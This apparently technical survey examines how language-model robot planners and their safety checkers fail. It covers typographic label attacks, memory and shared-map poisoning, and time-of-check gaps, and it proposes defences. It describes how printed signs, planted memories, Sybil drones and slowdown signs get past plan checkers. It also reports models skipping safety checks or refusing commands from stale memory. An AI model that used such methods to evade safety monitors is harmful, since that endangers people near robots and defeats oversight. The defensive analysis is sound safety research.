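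Tagging speech by its source may not be enough if the language model can ignore the tag. When Steinberg and Gal marked the operator's speech as verified and the false warning as coming from an unknown speaker, InternVL's halting rate fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, but GPT-5-Nano's changed little and the other two models' rose slightly. Moving the operator's instructions out of the audio transcript into a separate text channel worked better, with rates of 2.2% to 3.9% across the four models.

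A program outside the language model could enforce the tags with a simple rule: words from the scene may add a ban but never remove one. Let φ<sub>M</sub> be the formula from a map built without those words, and let φ<sub>T</sub> contain any extra bans based on signs or speech. The checker then requires

φ = φ<sub>M</sub> ∧ φ<sub>T</sub>,

where ∧ means "and". Every plan that satisfies φ also satisfies φ<sub>M</sub>, so false words can't make the checker approve a plan that it would have rejected without them. The notice about trained staff would have no effect on the hallway ban, while a "wet floor" sign could still keep the robot out. This works only if the words never influence φ<sub>M</sub>, so the software must also blur text before it classifies objects, and `inspect` must not turn writing into untagged facts.

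If signs can only add restrictions, the robot will make more false refusals. Anyone with a convincing warning sign could close a hallway to it, and it would ignore genuine signs that give permission. Burbano and colleagues object to removing all text from a robot's input, because self-driving cars already have trouble with workers who direct traffic using signs. They think that authenticating instructions can work in a closed setting such as a household, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone, where the robot can't know in advance whom to trust. An office is more like a household, so its manager could lift restrictions through a separate, authenticated channel, and the robot could treat every sign in the building as a possible warning.

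## False entries that stay in maps and long-term memory

A robot may detect a misleading sign or a spoofed laser return for only a second or two, but the resulting map entry can last much longer. This is because the robot adds to a stored description of the building rather than creating a new one for every request, and later plans and checks use whatever is already stored.

### How an observation becomes a stored entry

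To fill a labelled grid, the mapping software outlines an object in the camera image, uses depth measurements to locate it in the room, and writes its name into the grid cells it occupies. A scene graph like RoboGuard's instead stores the name once per object. A text memory holds sentences such as "the mugs are in the left-hand cupboard", which a language model retrieves when a later request seems related.

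*Ask to Evolve* (2026) describes a robot that can inspect its past evidence and revisit remembered places to update its records. A grid cell that holds only the word "spatula" contains no evidence to inspect. RoboGuard continually rereads its graph, but rereading a false entry gives the checker the same false answer every time, because it doesn't involve looking at the object again.

### A false label that reached the gripper

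Iranmanesh and Liu traced a false entry from the camera image to the robot's gripper. They used the HomeRobot benchmark's simulated household robot, which searches a furnished home for a named object, picks it up and takes it somewhere else. Each attacked home contained the real object and a printed label with that object's name. CLIP matched the text on the label to the request, as it does in other typographic attacks.

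The robot's weaknesses limited the test. Without an attack, it completed only 10 of 1,199 episodes. It never found the object in 860, failed to pick it up in 159 and failed to reach the destination in 121. In the remaining 49, it failed only to put the object down. The researchers kept these 49 and the 10 completed episodes because the robot had picked up the right object in all 59.

With the label present, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 episodes, or 67.8%. In 37 of the 40, the wrong object was the label itself. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough, without modelling contact, so a real gripper might not have been able to pick up the label. In the other three episodes, a knife partly hid the label. CLIP responded to the writing behind the knife, and the robot picked up the knife.

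The knife cases are the most relevant to a plan checker. In the map, the knife's position was labeled with the requested object's name, so a rule about blades would probably not have applied. The experiment had no safety checker, so this is an inference.

A stricter threshold would not have helped, because any threshold high enough to reject the label would also have rejected the real goal object. The software accepted a match if CLIP's similarity score reached 0.28. In episodes without an attack, the real goal object scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. But a label that CLIP could read clearly also scored about 0.28 to 0.30, because the software compared the label and the real object with the same words. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the label never reached the threshold, which the researchers attribute to viewing angle, obstruction and poor framing.

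After a match, the software wrote the name into a grid of 5 cm cells, and the name stayed there after the label left the camera's view. In several episodes, the robot saw the label early, explored for a few seconds and then came back for it. In all 40 successful attacks, the robot acted on the stored name and position without classifying the object again.

However, the label was back in view when the robot picked something up, so a second look would have run the same classifier on the same writing. The study therefore shows that the robot didn't take a second look, but it doesn't show that a second look would have helped.

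Written words do not fool HomeRobot's normal detector, DETIC, in this way. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on such models, and separately confirmed that written words could fool EmbCLIP, a navigation system built on CLIP. The set-up also favoured the attack, because the robot normally saw the label before the real object. The 67.8% was measured on a modified robot in simulation, on the few episodes it could nearly complete.

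### How many honest observations undo a false one

In that experiment, one accepted match was enough to commit the robot. Many maps combine repeated observations instead. According to the survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), the usual method for detailed maps is Bayesian updating, in which each cell holds a probability for every label and each new image revises it. With only two possible labels, equally likely at the start, the rule is

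new odds of "knife" = old odds × p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the detector gives "knife" in the new image.

Suppose one false observation gives "spatula" a probability of 99%. The odds are then 99 to 1 against "knife". Each later honest observation gives "knife" 70%, which multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33:

| Honest observations after the false one | Odds, knife to spatula | Probability of "knife" |
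|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 12.7 to 99 | 11% |
| 5 | 69 to 99 | 41% |
| 6 | 161 to 99 | 62% |
| 9 | 2,050 to 99 | 95% |

"Knife" becomes the more likely label again after six correct observations and reaches 95% after nine. The order of the observations makes no difference. If the three correct observations came first, "knife" would reach 93%, and the single false one would then cut it to 11%. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) illustrates the same problem and proposes giving less weight to overconfident observations.

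The standard rule also assumes that the observations are independent, as *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (2023) explains. A robot that faces the knife from a bad angle for two seconds might record 20 nearly identical images. If each image gives "spatula" a 70% probability, the odds in favour of "spatula" reach about 23 million to 1, even though the robot has effectively had only one look.

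Some maps cap label probabilities so that they can adapt to new evidence. If no label can exceed 97%, five correct observations at 70% are enough to overturn a false label, however many images supported it. But the cap also limits how much correct observations can protect a true label. Even after a hundred of them, one false observation at 99% would reduce a correct "knife" label from 97% to 25%.

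Other maps choose between conflicting labels instead of adding up the evidence. When two labels disagree, the orchard robot described in *Active Robotic Perception for Disease Detection and Mapping in Apple Trees* (2026) keeps the one with the higher confidence. Under such a rule, a false label at 99% would outlast any number of correct observations at 70%, unless the map also lowered its stored confidence after each disagreement.

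All of these rules need the robot to look again. If it never returns to a place, the number of honest observations stays at zero and the false entry never changes. Some false entries also keep the robot away. If the map wrongly lists a person in the hallway, the checker bans the hallway, and the robot may never get close enough to detect that it is empty. When the map instead omits a person who is there, the robot can correct the entry when it arrives, but by then the checker has already approved the plan.

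### False memories in words

Service robots increasingly keep long-term memories in text. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes PHILIA, an assistant that remembers people's preferences, the names of places and past tasks. Before PHILIA sends a task to a robot, it checks for authorization, confirmation and robot readiness, which includes having a map and a known position on it. The paper doesn't list a check for whether a remembered fact is true.

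A false conclusion can also become a permanent rule. Abaza, Staicu and Doicin (2026), in *A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots*, store a vision-language model's answers about where an instruction should send the robot. If the model gives the same answer often and consistently enough, the software turns it into a fixed rule and stops asking the model. The researchers note that this tests whether the answers are stable, not whether they are correct. If a sign misled the model the same way every time, the wrong answer would pass the test. They also took a rule learned on one physical robot and installed it on a second, and a false rule could spread the same way.

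Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, measured what outdated text does to a language model that has to act on it. The model moved across a simulated frozen lake of 64 squares, some of which were deadly holes. Its memory had one sentence per square saying whether the square was safe. In the main test, the researchers changed about 14% of the squares and left the memory as it was. The model could also read an accurate, up-to-date description of the whole lake. The table shows how often it died in 250 runs per condition:

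| Model | No memory | Outdated memory | Outdated memory after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Every model did worse with the outdated memory than with none, even though it was also given the correct information. In the audit, the model compared its memories with the current description, ten at a time, and discarded any that conflicted with it. The audit worked much less well when GPT-4o checked all 64 memories at once, and the model still died in 66.0% of runs.

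The false memories came from ordinary changes rather than an attacker, and the lake is far simpler than a home. Still, the result suggests that accurate current data may not protect a checker like RoboGuard if the model that writes its formulas also reads an old, false note.

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry that a system will retrieve later. Most of the evidence comes from software agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers but have no body. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agents and found that attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. It notes that agents retrieve stored entries without checking their origin. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the AgentPoison attack of 2024 succeeded more than 80% of the time, even though fewer than 0.1% of the stored entries were false.

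*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that one of AgentPoison's targets was a driving agent. This is the closest case to a robot, and nobody appears to have published a similar attack on the text memory of a household or service robot. The percentages from software agents can't substitute for such a test, because a robot's memory may take in different material and its mistakes have physical effects.

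How long a false entry keeps causing harm is a separate measurement. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite for software agents, plants a false observation and measures how widely its effects recur in later tasks under different memory systems. In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues recommend that robot testers also continue after the attack ends and record how long detection and recovery take. The household study couldn't measure lasting harm because it tracked each false label only within a single task.

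### Maps shared between robots

A robot that inherits a team's shared memory also inherits the errors in it, including errors about rooms the robot has never seen. Sharing memory can still make robots much more useful. In *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) tested a newly arrived robot on 166 search tasks in simulated homes. The robot found the target in 24.1% of tasks without any memory, and in 77.1% to 82.5% with the merged memories of two robots that had each explored half of the home.

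In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) corrupted such a map on three physical robots. The robots built a joint 3D model of a room by exchanging neural networks trained on their own camera data. The attack replaced most of one robot's messages with a network trained on an altered room. The finished map contained an obstacle that did not exist, and a real hazard blended into the wall.

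Their defence accepts data over a communication link only after gathering enough evidence that nobody has tampered with the link. The evidence comes from measurements such as how often messages arrive, and the detector that interprets them only has to be better than chance. With this defence, the map built under attack differed from one built without an attack by only about 2.3 cm. However, the method checks only the link, so false entries from an honest robot fooled by a misleading sign would still arrive over a trusted link.

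Checking the content of a shared map is harder. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) simulated eight drones mapping buildings, tunnels and forests together. One compromised drone invented extra team members that reported walls where there were none. When it invented eight crude fakes, the uncompromised drones left 45% of the office space unexplored because they treated it as blocked or already mapped.

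Every cell in these maps records who reported it. When a drone later observes a cell directly, it compares it with the report. If the drone reaches 99% confidence that more than 2% of a team member's reports are wrong, it deletes all of that member's reports. This restored almost all of the exploration but was much less effective at removing false data. Against the more careful attackers, 3,000 to 4,800 false cells remained in a typical map.

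A few false walls can block a route even when thousands of correct reports about empty space keep the overall error rate low. Mahesh and colleagues therefore added a separate test for walls. A plan checker has the same problem, because a source can be right about every plant and chair but wrong about the one person in the hallway.

Quarantine worked better. Each drone set aside all reports from a team member until it had seen that member's body, or until two drones it had already seen confirmed that member. The number of false cells fell to about 60, the same as without an attack. Without an attack, these precautions increased the time to explore 90% of the space from 134 to 155 seconds. Two compromised drones could still get about 1,400 false cells into the map, probably by vouching for each other's fake team members. The researchers did not test a real drone that sends false data under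 its own name, which is the closest equivalent to an uncompromised robot that receives misleading camera images.

When a shared map relies on other robots' reports to correct a false entry, the entry stays in the map until those reports arrive. In *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022), two of eight simulated robots submitted false maps. Their data could remain in the merged map until enough other robots had reported on the same area. A plan checker that read the map before then would have used the false entries.

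### Recording where an entry came from and when

Most ways of correcting a map depend on knowing where each entry came from. Yan and colleagues propose that a shared memory should record each observation, which robot made it, when, and how fresh it is. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds a confidence level and argues that a system should be able to recheck old memories, give them less weight or forget them.

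Forgetting can be dangerous if the software does it carelessly. If the entry "person in hallway" expires and the map then lists nobody there, the checker lifts the ban. An expired entry should make the hallway's state unknown, and the checker should treat an unknown region as occupied. The robot could then enter region r only if

t − t<sub>r</sub> ≤ T,

where t is the current time, t<sub>r</sub> is when the robot last saw the region empty, and T is how long that observation remains valid. With T set to 10 minutes, a robot that sees the hallway once an hour would have to stay out for 50 minutes of every hour, unless it first went to the doorway to look. Expiry also does nothing about a false sign that is still on the wall, because each new look renews the false entry.

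Iranmanesh and Liu propose three defences for the household robot but did not test them. The first is to classify the object again just before picking it up. A second look makes most sense before actions the robot can't undo, such as pouring a liquid or handing someone a knife. It is useful only if it provides different evidence, perhaps from another angle, with the writing blurred or from another type of sensor.

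The model doing the second check may also repeat what it has read in the map. Sun and Zhang gave models a picture of the lake and asked which memories were out of date. GLM-5.1, which had done this well from text, flagged 4.5% of the memories that called a deadly hole safe and 5.0% of the correct ones, so its answers hardly depended on the picture. Asking the model what it sees before showing it the stored entry might avoid this.

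Their second proposal is to add a label to the permanent map only after the robot has confirmed it from several angles or distances. This should remove errors caused by glare or an unlucky view, but it would be less effective against a sign that is readable from everywhere in the room. The third is to look for printed text in the image and, if any is found, require further checks before storing the label.

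Quarantining every new entry would be dangerous too, because the checker would ignore a person the robot had seen only once. As with words from signs, an unconfirmed entry should be able to add a restriction but not relax one. In the office, one sighting of a person should be enough to ban the robot from the hallway, and lifting the ban should take several clear views of an empty hallway. The kitchen rule works the other way round, so the software needs access to the safety rules to determine which entries to hold back.

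Rollback removes a source's entries after someone finds that the source was unreliable. If an alarm shows that the LiDAR was under attack between 10:40 and 10:50, the software can delete everything the LiDAR contributed during those minutes. This is simple in a Bayesian map that stores log odds. Each observation adds log(p / (1 − p)), so the software can subtract the false ones if it kept a record of them. If the map caps its probabilities, subtraction no longer gives the right answer, and the software has to recalculate each affected cell from the remaining observations.

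Text memories are harder to roll back. A language model may have merged a false sentence into a summary, or the software may have turned it into a fixed rule like those of Abaza and colleagues. Removing the original sentence leaves the summary and the rule in place, unless each records which entries it came from.

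## Changes in the scene between the check and the action

A map can be correct when the checker approves a plan and out of date by the time the robot acts. Suppose the map correctly lists nobody in the office hallway, and the checker approves the plan to inspect the box. Six seconds later, someone walks out of the storage room into the hallway, and the robot drives in after them. This problem differs from false labels and forged readings that can remain in a map, because every entry here was true when the software wrote it.

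Let W<sub>c</sub> be the scene at the time of the check and W<sub>a</sub> the scene at the time of the action. The failure is then

p ⊨ φ<sub>W<sub>c</sub></sub> and p ⊭ φ<sub>W<sub>a</sub></sub>.

The plan obeyed the rules in the scene the checker knew about and breaks them in the scene the robot meets.

### A race known from operating systems

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, in which a program with special privileges checks that a file is safe to open and then opens whatever file has that name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. Operating systems can prevent this by combining the check and the opening into one step, or by having the program keep a reference to the file itself instead of its name.

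Robots have the same weakness with names. If someone swaps two mugs after the check, a robot told to pick up the mug at a stored position takes the wrong one. The remedies are harder to apply to robots because nothing can keep a hallway from changing while a language model runs. A locked door or a gripper already holding the right object comes close, but most of a building can't be secured in either way.

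Some changes are accidental. People walk in, and objects slip. If people enter the hallway at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that someone enters during a gap of T seconds is

1 − e<sup>−T/600</sup>,

which is about 1.3% for 8 seconds and 4.9% for 30 seconds. Halving the gap roughly halves the risk.

An adversary, however, can watch the robot and wait until it has set off before changing the scene. The chance that a change falls between the check and the action is then close to 100%, as long as the gap is long enough for a person to act in. If the adversary needs only two seconds, shortening the gap from 30 seconds to 8 makes little difference.

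### Evidence from software agents and simulated robots

Most measurements of this problem come from studies of software agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each needing at least two actions. They judged by hand that 56 had a possible flaw, in which a later step assumes that what an earlier step read has not changed.

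They then tried three defences. Rewording the user's request reduced the number of flawed plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that checked for risky pairs of actions caught 25% of the flaws in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Fusing the two actions into one cut the gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8%.

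None of this is evidence about robots. The most successful defence, combining the check and the action into a single step, is also the least transferable, because a robot can't look down a hallway and drive along it in a single step.

The closest robot experiment is a simulation, *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It ran 14 models that control robot arms through 8,000 tasks twice, once undisturbed and once with a single change partway through, such as a moved target or a shifted camera. The change was triggered when the gripper came close to the object, and the two runs were identical until then. Success fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the model. After the change, each model failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it had completed undisturbed.

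Part of the problem is that many of these models select several movements at once and execute them all before observing the scene again. But observing more often did not remove the loss at any setting the researchers tried.

The changes came at a bad moment for the robot, as an adversary's would, but the researchers did not design them to cause harm. They measured whether the robot finished its task, not whether it hit anything. No published study seems to have tested a physical robot with someone deliberately timing the change.

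### How long an approval lasts

For a rule about keeping away from people, simple geometry gives the time for which an approval stays valid. Let d be the distance to the nearest person, s the separation the rule requires, v<sub>h</sub> the person's speed and v<sub>r</sub> the robot's. In the worst case they head straight for each other, so after t seconds the distance could have shrunk to

d − (v<sub>h</sub> + v<sub>r</sub>)t.

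The rule still holds if this is at least s, which gives

t ≤ (d − s) / (v<sub>h</sub> + v<sub>r</sub>).

A current machinery standard, ISO 13855:2024, supplies the human speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives it as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm. With a person 5 metres away, a required separation of 1 metre and a robot moving at 1 m/s, the approval lasts

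(5 − 1) / (1.6 + 1) ≈ 1.5 seconds.

This estimate is generous because, according to ISO, the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 m/s would cut the time to 0.8 seconds. Even if the person isn't running, a robot that takes half a second to stop has only about one second to notice them and react.

The distance d must also allow for people the robot can't see. If a closed door is 2 metres ahead, someone could be standing behind it, so the approval lasts less than 0.4 seconds.

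The clock starts when the sensor records the scene, not when the checker gives its verdict, so the checker's own thinking time counts. In their comparison of robot guardrails, Wang and colleagues measured how long each one took per task, leaving out the planner and the simulator. The last column below shows how far a person could walk in that time at 1.6 m/s:

| Checker | How it decides | Time per task | Distance walked |
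|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules, no language model | About 0 s | About 0 m |
| Llama Guard, EMBGuard | One call to a small trained model | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.2–1.0 m |
| RoboGuard | Language model writes formulas | 7.59 s | 12.1 m |
| MADRA | Several language-model agents debate | 9.72 s | 15.6 m |
| RoboSafe | Language model reviews every action | 22.81 s | 36.5 m |

These times are totals for a whole task, which can include several checks. RoboSafe's time is spread over many small actions. But if RoboGuard spent its 7.59 seconds on one check while the robot stood still, the nearest person would have to be more than 13 metres away when the check began to guarantee that nobody was within 1 metre of the robot when the verdict arrived.

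Language models that run the robot directly are also slow. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) measured typical response times of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds per command for three cloud models with the full conversation in memory. A small model on a local computer took 1.26 seconds, but it broke the safety rules 156 times in five sessions of 100 commands, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times.

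A robot can still be carrying out a plan long after the approval has gone out of date. At 1 m/s, it needs 12 seconds to cross a 12-metre hallway, eight times the 1.5 seconds in the example. The RoboGuard tests included a map of an entire office floor, where one `goto` command could easily take a minute. A single approval at the start can't guarantee that the robot will keep its distance from people the whole way.

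Published tests can hide the effects of a slow checker's delay. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, point out that many simulators freeze the world while the model computes, which makes slow planners look better than they are. They instead advance the simulation by the time the model used. *Roboclock* (2026) similarly runs the scene forward through the delay before the model's new actions take effect.

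A robot can also miss observations while it computes. In *EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026), mobile robots succeeded in 255 of 648 missions when they lost no observations while computing, and in 218 when they did. Doubling the computing time reduced the 218 successes to 186. A slow checker may therefore work from a map that is both out of date and missing observations.

### Signs that slow the robot down

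An attacker can widen the gap between the check and the action without changing anything the checker tests. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) searched for readable signs that make a vision-language model reason for much longer than usual. The robot may still reach the same final decision, but it does so late.

The strongest sign, added digitally to road photographs, made one model take 6.96 times as long to respond. Random text had almost no effect. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer with random text in the picture and 47.7 seconds with an attack sign. The researchers also printed a sign and placed it in front of a camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office. Three models took 2.03, 2.06 and 4.74 times as long to respond as they did without the sign.

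The study shows a delay rather than an accident, because the vehicle was standing still and the system had no plan checker. If a sign slowed a 7.59-second check by the smallest of the three factors, the check would take about 15 seconds, during which a person could walk nearly 25 metres.

Whether this would happen depends on which model reads the sign. A delay in the planner does little harm if the checker reads a fresh map afterwards. RoboGuard's shielded model does not receive camera images, so a sign could slow it only if the mapping software copied the wording into the map. The vision-language model that answers `inspect` questions is more exposed. While it processes a sign, the checker keeps using the map's old entries.

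Han and colleagues recommend limiting response time and length, with a safe fallback when the model reaches either limit. They found that software can often recognize a long answer from its first 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so it need not wait for the limit. A plan checker's fallback has to be refusing the plan. An attacker could still use a sign to keep the robot idle, but that is usually better than counting an unfinished check as approval.

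### Checking again whenever the map changes

The most direct remedy is to repeat the check at every map update. RoboGuard does this, so it protected a person whom its robot discovered partway through a physical trial. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* reports that each check takes one language-model query of about 4,300 tokens, which RoboGuard's developers consider light enough for the robot's control loop.

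Repeated checks can still lag behind changes in the scene. Suppose each check takes C seconds and the next begins as soon as the last ends. A person who enters the map just after a check starts is missing from that check, and the next one finishes almost 2C seconds after they appeared. If C is 7.59 seconds, the delay is about 15 seconds. In that time, a robot moving at 1 m/s could cross the hallway, unless it waits for each verdict before moving.

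Much of this delay is avoidable for simple rules. The shielded model could write the office rule once, as a general ban on occupied regions, and ordinary code could fill in which regions are occupied. When a person moved, the system would only need to do a quick lookup and run the automaton. It would need to call the language model again only when something unfamiliar appeared.

Replacing the language model altogether would be a mistake. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time, but the harmful outcome still occurred in 35.55% of attacked episodes, compared with 23.85% for RoboGuard. RoboSafe reduced the rate to 5.75%, but it was the slowest of all and blocked 91% of safe instructions.

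Even an instant check would miss someone who enters the hallway while the robot's sensors face the other way.

### Watching the facts behind an approval

The robot could avoid repeating the whole check by storing each approval with a list of the facts it depends on, and withdrawing the approval when one of them changes. In the office, the approval to enter the hallway depends on the hallway being empty but not on the chairs in the lobby, so it would still stand if someone moved the chairs.

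*LOGIV* (2026) builds such a list for robot tasks. Its software turns a plan into a graph that links each step to the conditions it needs. Each link leads back to the earlier step that made the condition true, or to the starting state if the condition was already true. During execution, the software checks the order of the steps against the current state.

Roboticists call watching for such changes "execution monitoring". *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) defines it as sensing that takes place outside the robot's individual skills and is intended to lead to a response, such as halting or replanning. *ConditionNET* (2025) trains a vision-language model to recognise whether the conditions for an action hold. The model is fast enough to check them in every new camera image, and its data came from a real robot doing bartending tasks.

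Jiang and colleagues use the same idea to protect browser agents. Monitors record changes to the page while the model plans, and a validator aborts the action if a change could affect it. This shortens the gap between the check and the action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second.

RoboGuard would need to be modified to use this method because its formulas don't record the reason for a ban. The shielded model would also have to list the facts behind each formula. Approvals that depend on something being absent are more dangerous. If a hallway is empty, the map has no person to watch and there is no formula to attach that fact to. The list therefore has to include "nobody in the hallway", and the robot has to keep seeing the hallway to keep that fact current. The method would miss any fact that isn't on the list, such as a fresh spill on the floor.

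An ordinary program, rather than a language model, should monitor the scene. Bajrami and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after a disconnected camera was reconnected, because it relied on memory. Once the battery was low, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped its camera and distance checks for up to 15 turns in a row. This caused no violation because refusing to move was correct, but a monitor that skipped checks in the same way could miss a person.

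### Looking again before irreversible steps

The robot could also look again just before a step it can't undo, even if nothing in the map has changed. In *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025), a simulated robot does this before every subtask. It builds a new graph of what it sees, compares it with graphs from earlier successful runs, and changes its plan if they don't match. For example, it cleans a dirty pan before cooking.

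Looking again before acting lets the robot catch changes that its map missed, but the scene can still change after it looks. If looking and deciding take half a second, a person can walk 0.8 metres in that time, and pouring a drink takes several more seconds. An adversary only has to wait until the robot has looked before changing the scene. The robot's arm may also block the camera's view of the place where the robot is about to act.

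LIBERO-MAX shows that fresh information is not always enough for a simulated arm to complete its task. For every model, at least 87.7% of the tasks included both the change and a new observation after it, yet many of these runs still failed. For safety, a robot should respond to a mismatch by doing something simpler than finishing the task, such as holding still or putting the object down.

### A fast stop below the planner

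The last remedy is a small program that stops the robot when someone comes too close, without using a language model. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports that a decision on the robot's own computer typically takes 590 milliseconds, while the separate safety filter takes only 14 milliseconds. At the combined speed of 2.6 m/s from the earlier example, the person and robot get 1.5 metres closer during the decision and less than 4 centimetres closer during the filter's calculation.

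The machinery standard shows why this matters. Pilz gives the required distance as

S = K × T + supplements,

where K is the human speed and T runs from detection until the machine has stopped. With T at half a second, K × T is 0.8 metres. If the robot had to wait 4.9 seconds for a language model's decision to stop, it would be at least 7.8 metres. The supplements cover things like reach and measurement error, and a moving robot needs a further allowance for its own travel.

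Ignoring measurement error can be dangerous. Bajrami and colleagues added 10 centimetres of noise to simulated distance readings, and in 3 of the cloud models' 61 violations the reading was acceptable but the true distance was not. The stop also needs sensor data that an attacker hasn't corrupted, which is a reason to give it separate obstacle detection.

Like other limits that ignore labels, a fast stop can't replace the checker. Stopping can also create a hazard if the robot is carrying something hot, like the mug in *Physical AI*'s example. Setting the mug down is a sensible fallback only if a suitable surface is within reach. Before continuing, the robot has to check that the area is clear, the load is stable and the goal still makes sense.

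## When the planner and the checker share one view of the scene

When a robot has both a language-model planner and a plan checker, the planner is meant to avoid harmful plans and the checker to block any that the planner proposes anyway. Both usually read the same map, so a false map can defeat both safeguards. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

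In the office, the planner may be well behaved or jailbroken, and the map may or may not show the person in the hallway:

| Planner | Person on the map | Person missing from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Well behaved | Avoids the hallway | Plans to use the hallway, and the checker approves |
| Jailbroken | Plans to use the hallway, and the checker rejects it | Plans to use the hallway, and the checker approves |

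The checker changes the outcome in only one of the four cases, when the planner is jailbroken and the map is accurate. It protects against bad plans but not against bad perception. If a person is missing from the map, a dangerous plan also becomes more likely, because even a planner that hasn't been jailbroken may send the robot down a hallway that looks empty.

### How much a shared cause matters

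Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how often two redundant parts fail together. Suppose each of two perception channels misses a hazard with probability q. A share β of those misses comes from a cause that affects both channels, and the rest are independent. Then

P(both miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term covers the shared misses, and the second covers hazards that both channels happen to miss separately. If q is 1% and β is 10%, the result is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11%. Other values of β give:

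| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| 0% (fully independent) | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% (shared perception) | 1% |

Even a 1% share doubles the rate of joint misses. At 10%, nearly all the joint misses come from the shared cause, so eliminating every other miss in both channels would barely help. The last row describes a checker that reads the planner's map. Nobody appears to have measured β for household or office robots, so a designer who adds a second channel can't assume the result will be close to the first row.

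These figures describe accidental failures, but an attacker aims for the cause that both channels share. Suppose an attacker can fool a certain kind of sensor 90% of the time. If both channels depend on that sensor, one attack defeats both 90% of the time. If they use different sensors, the attacker needs two attacks, and if each independently works 90% of the time, both work 81% of the time. In this example, separation therefore reduces accidental misses by a factor of up to 100, but reduces a capable attacker's success rate by only a tenth. Separation helps against attackers mainly because they have to fool two kinds of sensor at the same place and time.

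### A simple detector with a proof

The main remedy is to give the safety system its own way of detecting obstacles. Aircraft engineers already duplicate controllers in this way. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers call this kind of pairing a Simplex architecture.

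*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a self-driving car's perception. The usual driving software, with its neural networks, forms the "mission layer". A separate "safety layer" looks for obstacles using Depth Clustering, an older algorithm that needs only LiDAR points and geometry. For each vertical column of laser beams, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which should hit the ground, and works upwards, calculating the slope between each point and the next. The slope stays near zero on flat ground, and where it changes by more than a threshold (10 degrees in the tests), the algorithm marks an obstacle.

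This is simple enough for a proof of when detection is certain. The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant object must be taller to catch enough of them. The condition has the form

y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the LiDAR. For the LiDAR on Waymo's cars, the minimum height was under half a metre everywhere within the sensor's 75-metre range.

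If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the mission layer has missed, and the car might hit it before stopping, the car brakes. This works only below a certain speed. Let D be the distance available for stopping, L the system's delay and B the car's braking deceleration. The car needs

D = vL + v² / (2B)

to stop from speed v, so the highest safe speed is

v = √((BL)² + 2BD) − BL.

In the simulated tests this came to 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. An office robot that brakes at 1 m/s², reacts in 0.1 seconds and has 2 metres to stop could travel at up to 1.9 m/s. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it would not cover someone walking towards the robot.

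Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and the researchers' software matched 7,402 of them to a detection. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, and concluded that the detector had missed nothing. The result is strong, but it depends on their own judgement of those 163 cases. Many of the 7,565 labels also probably mark the same objects in successive frames.

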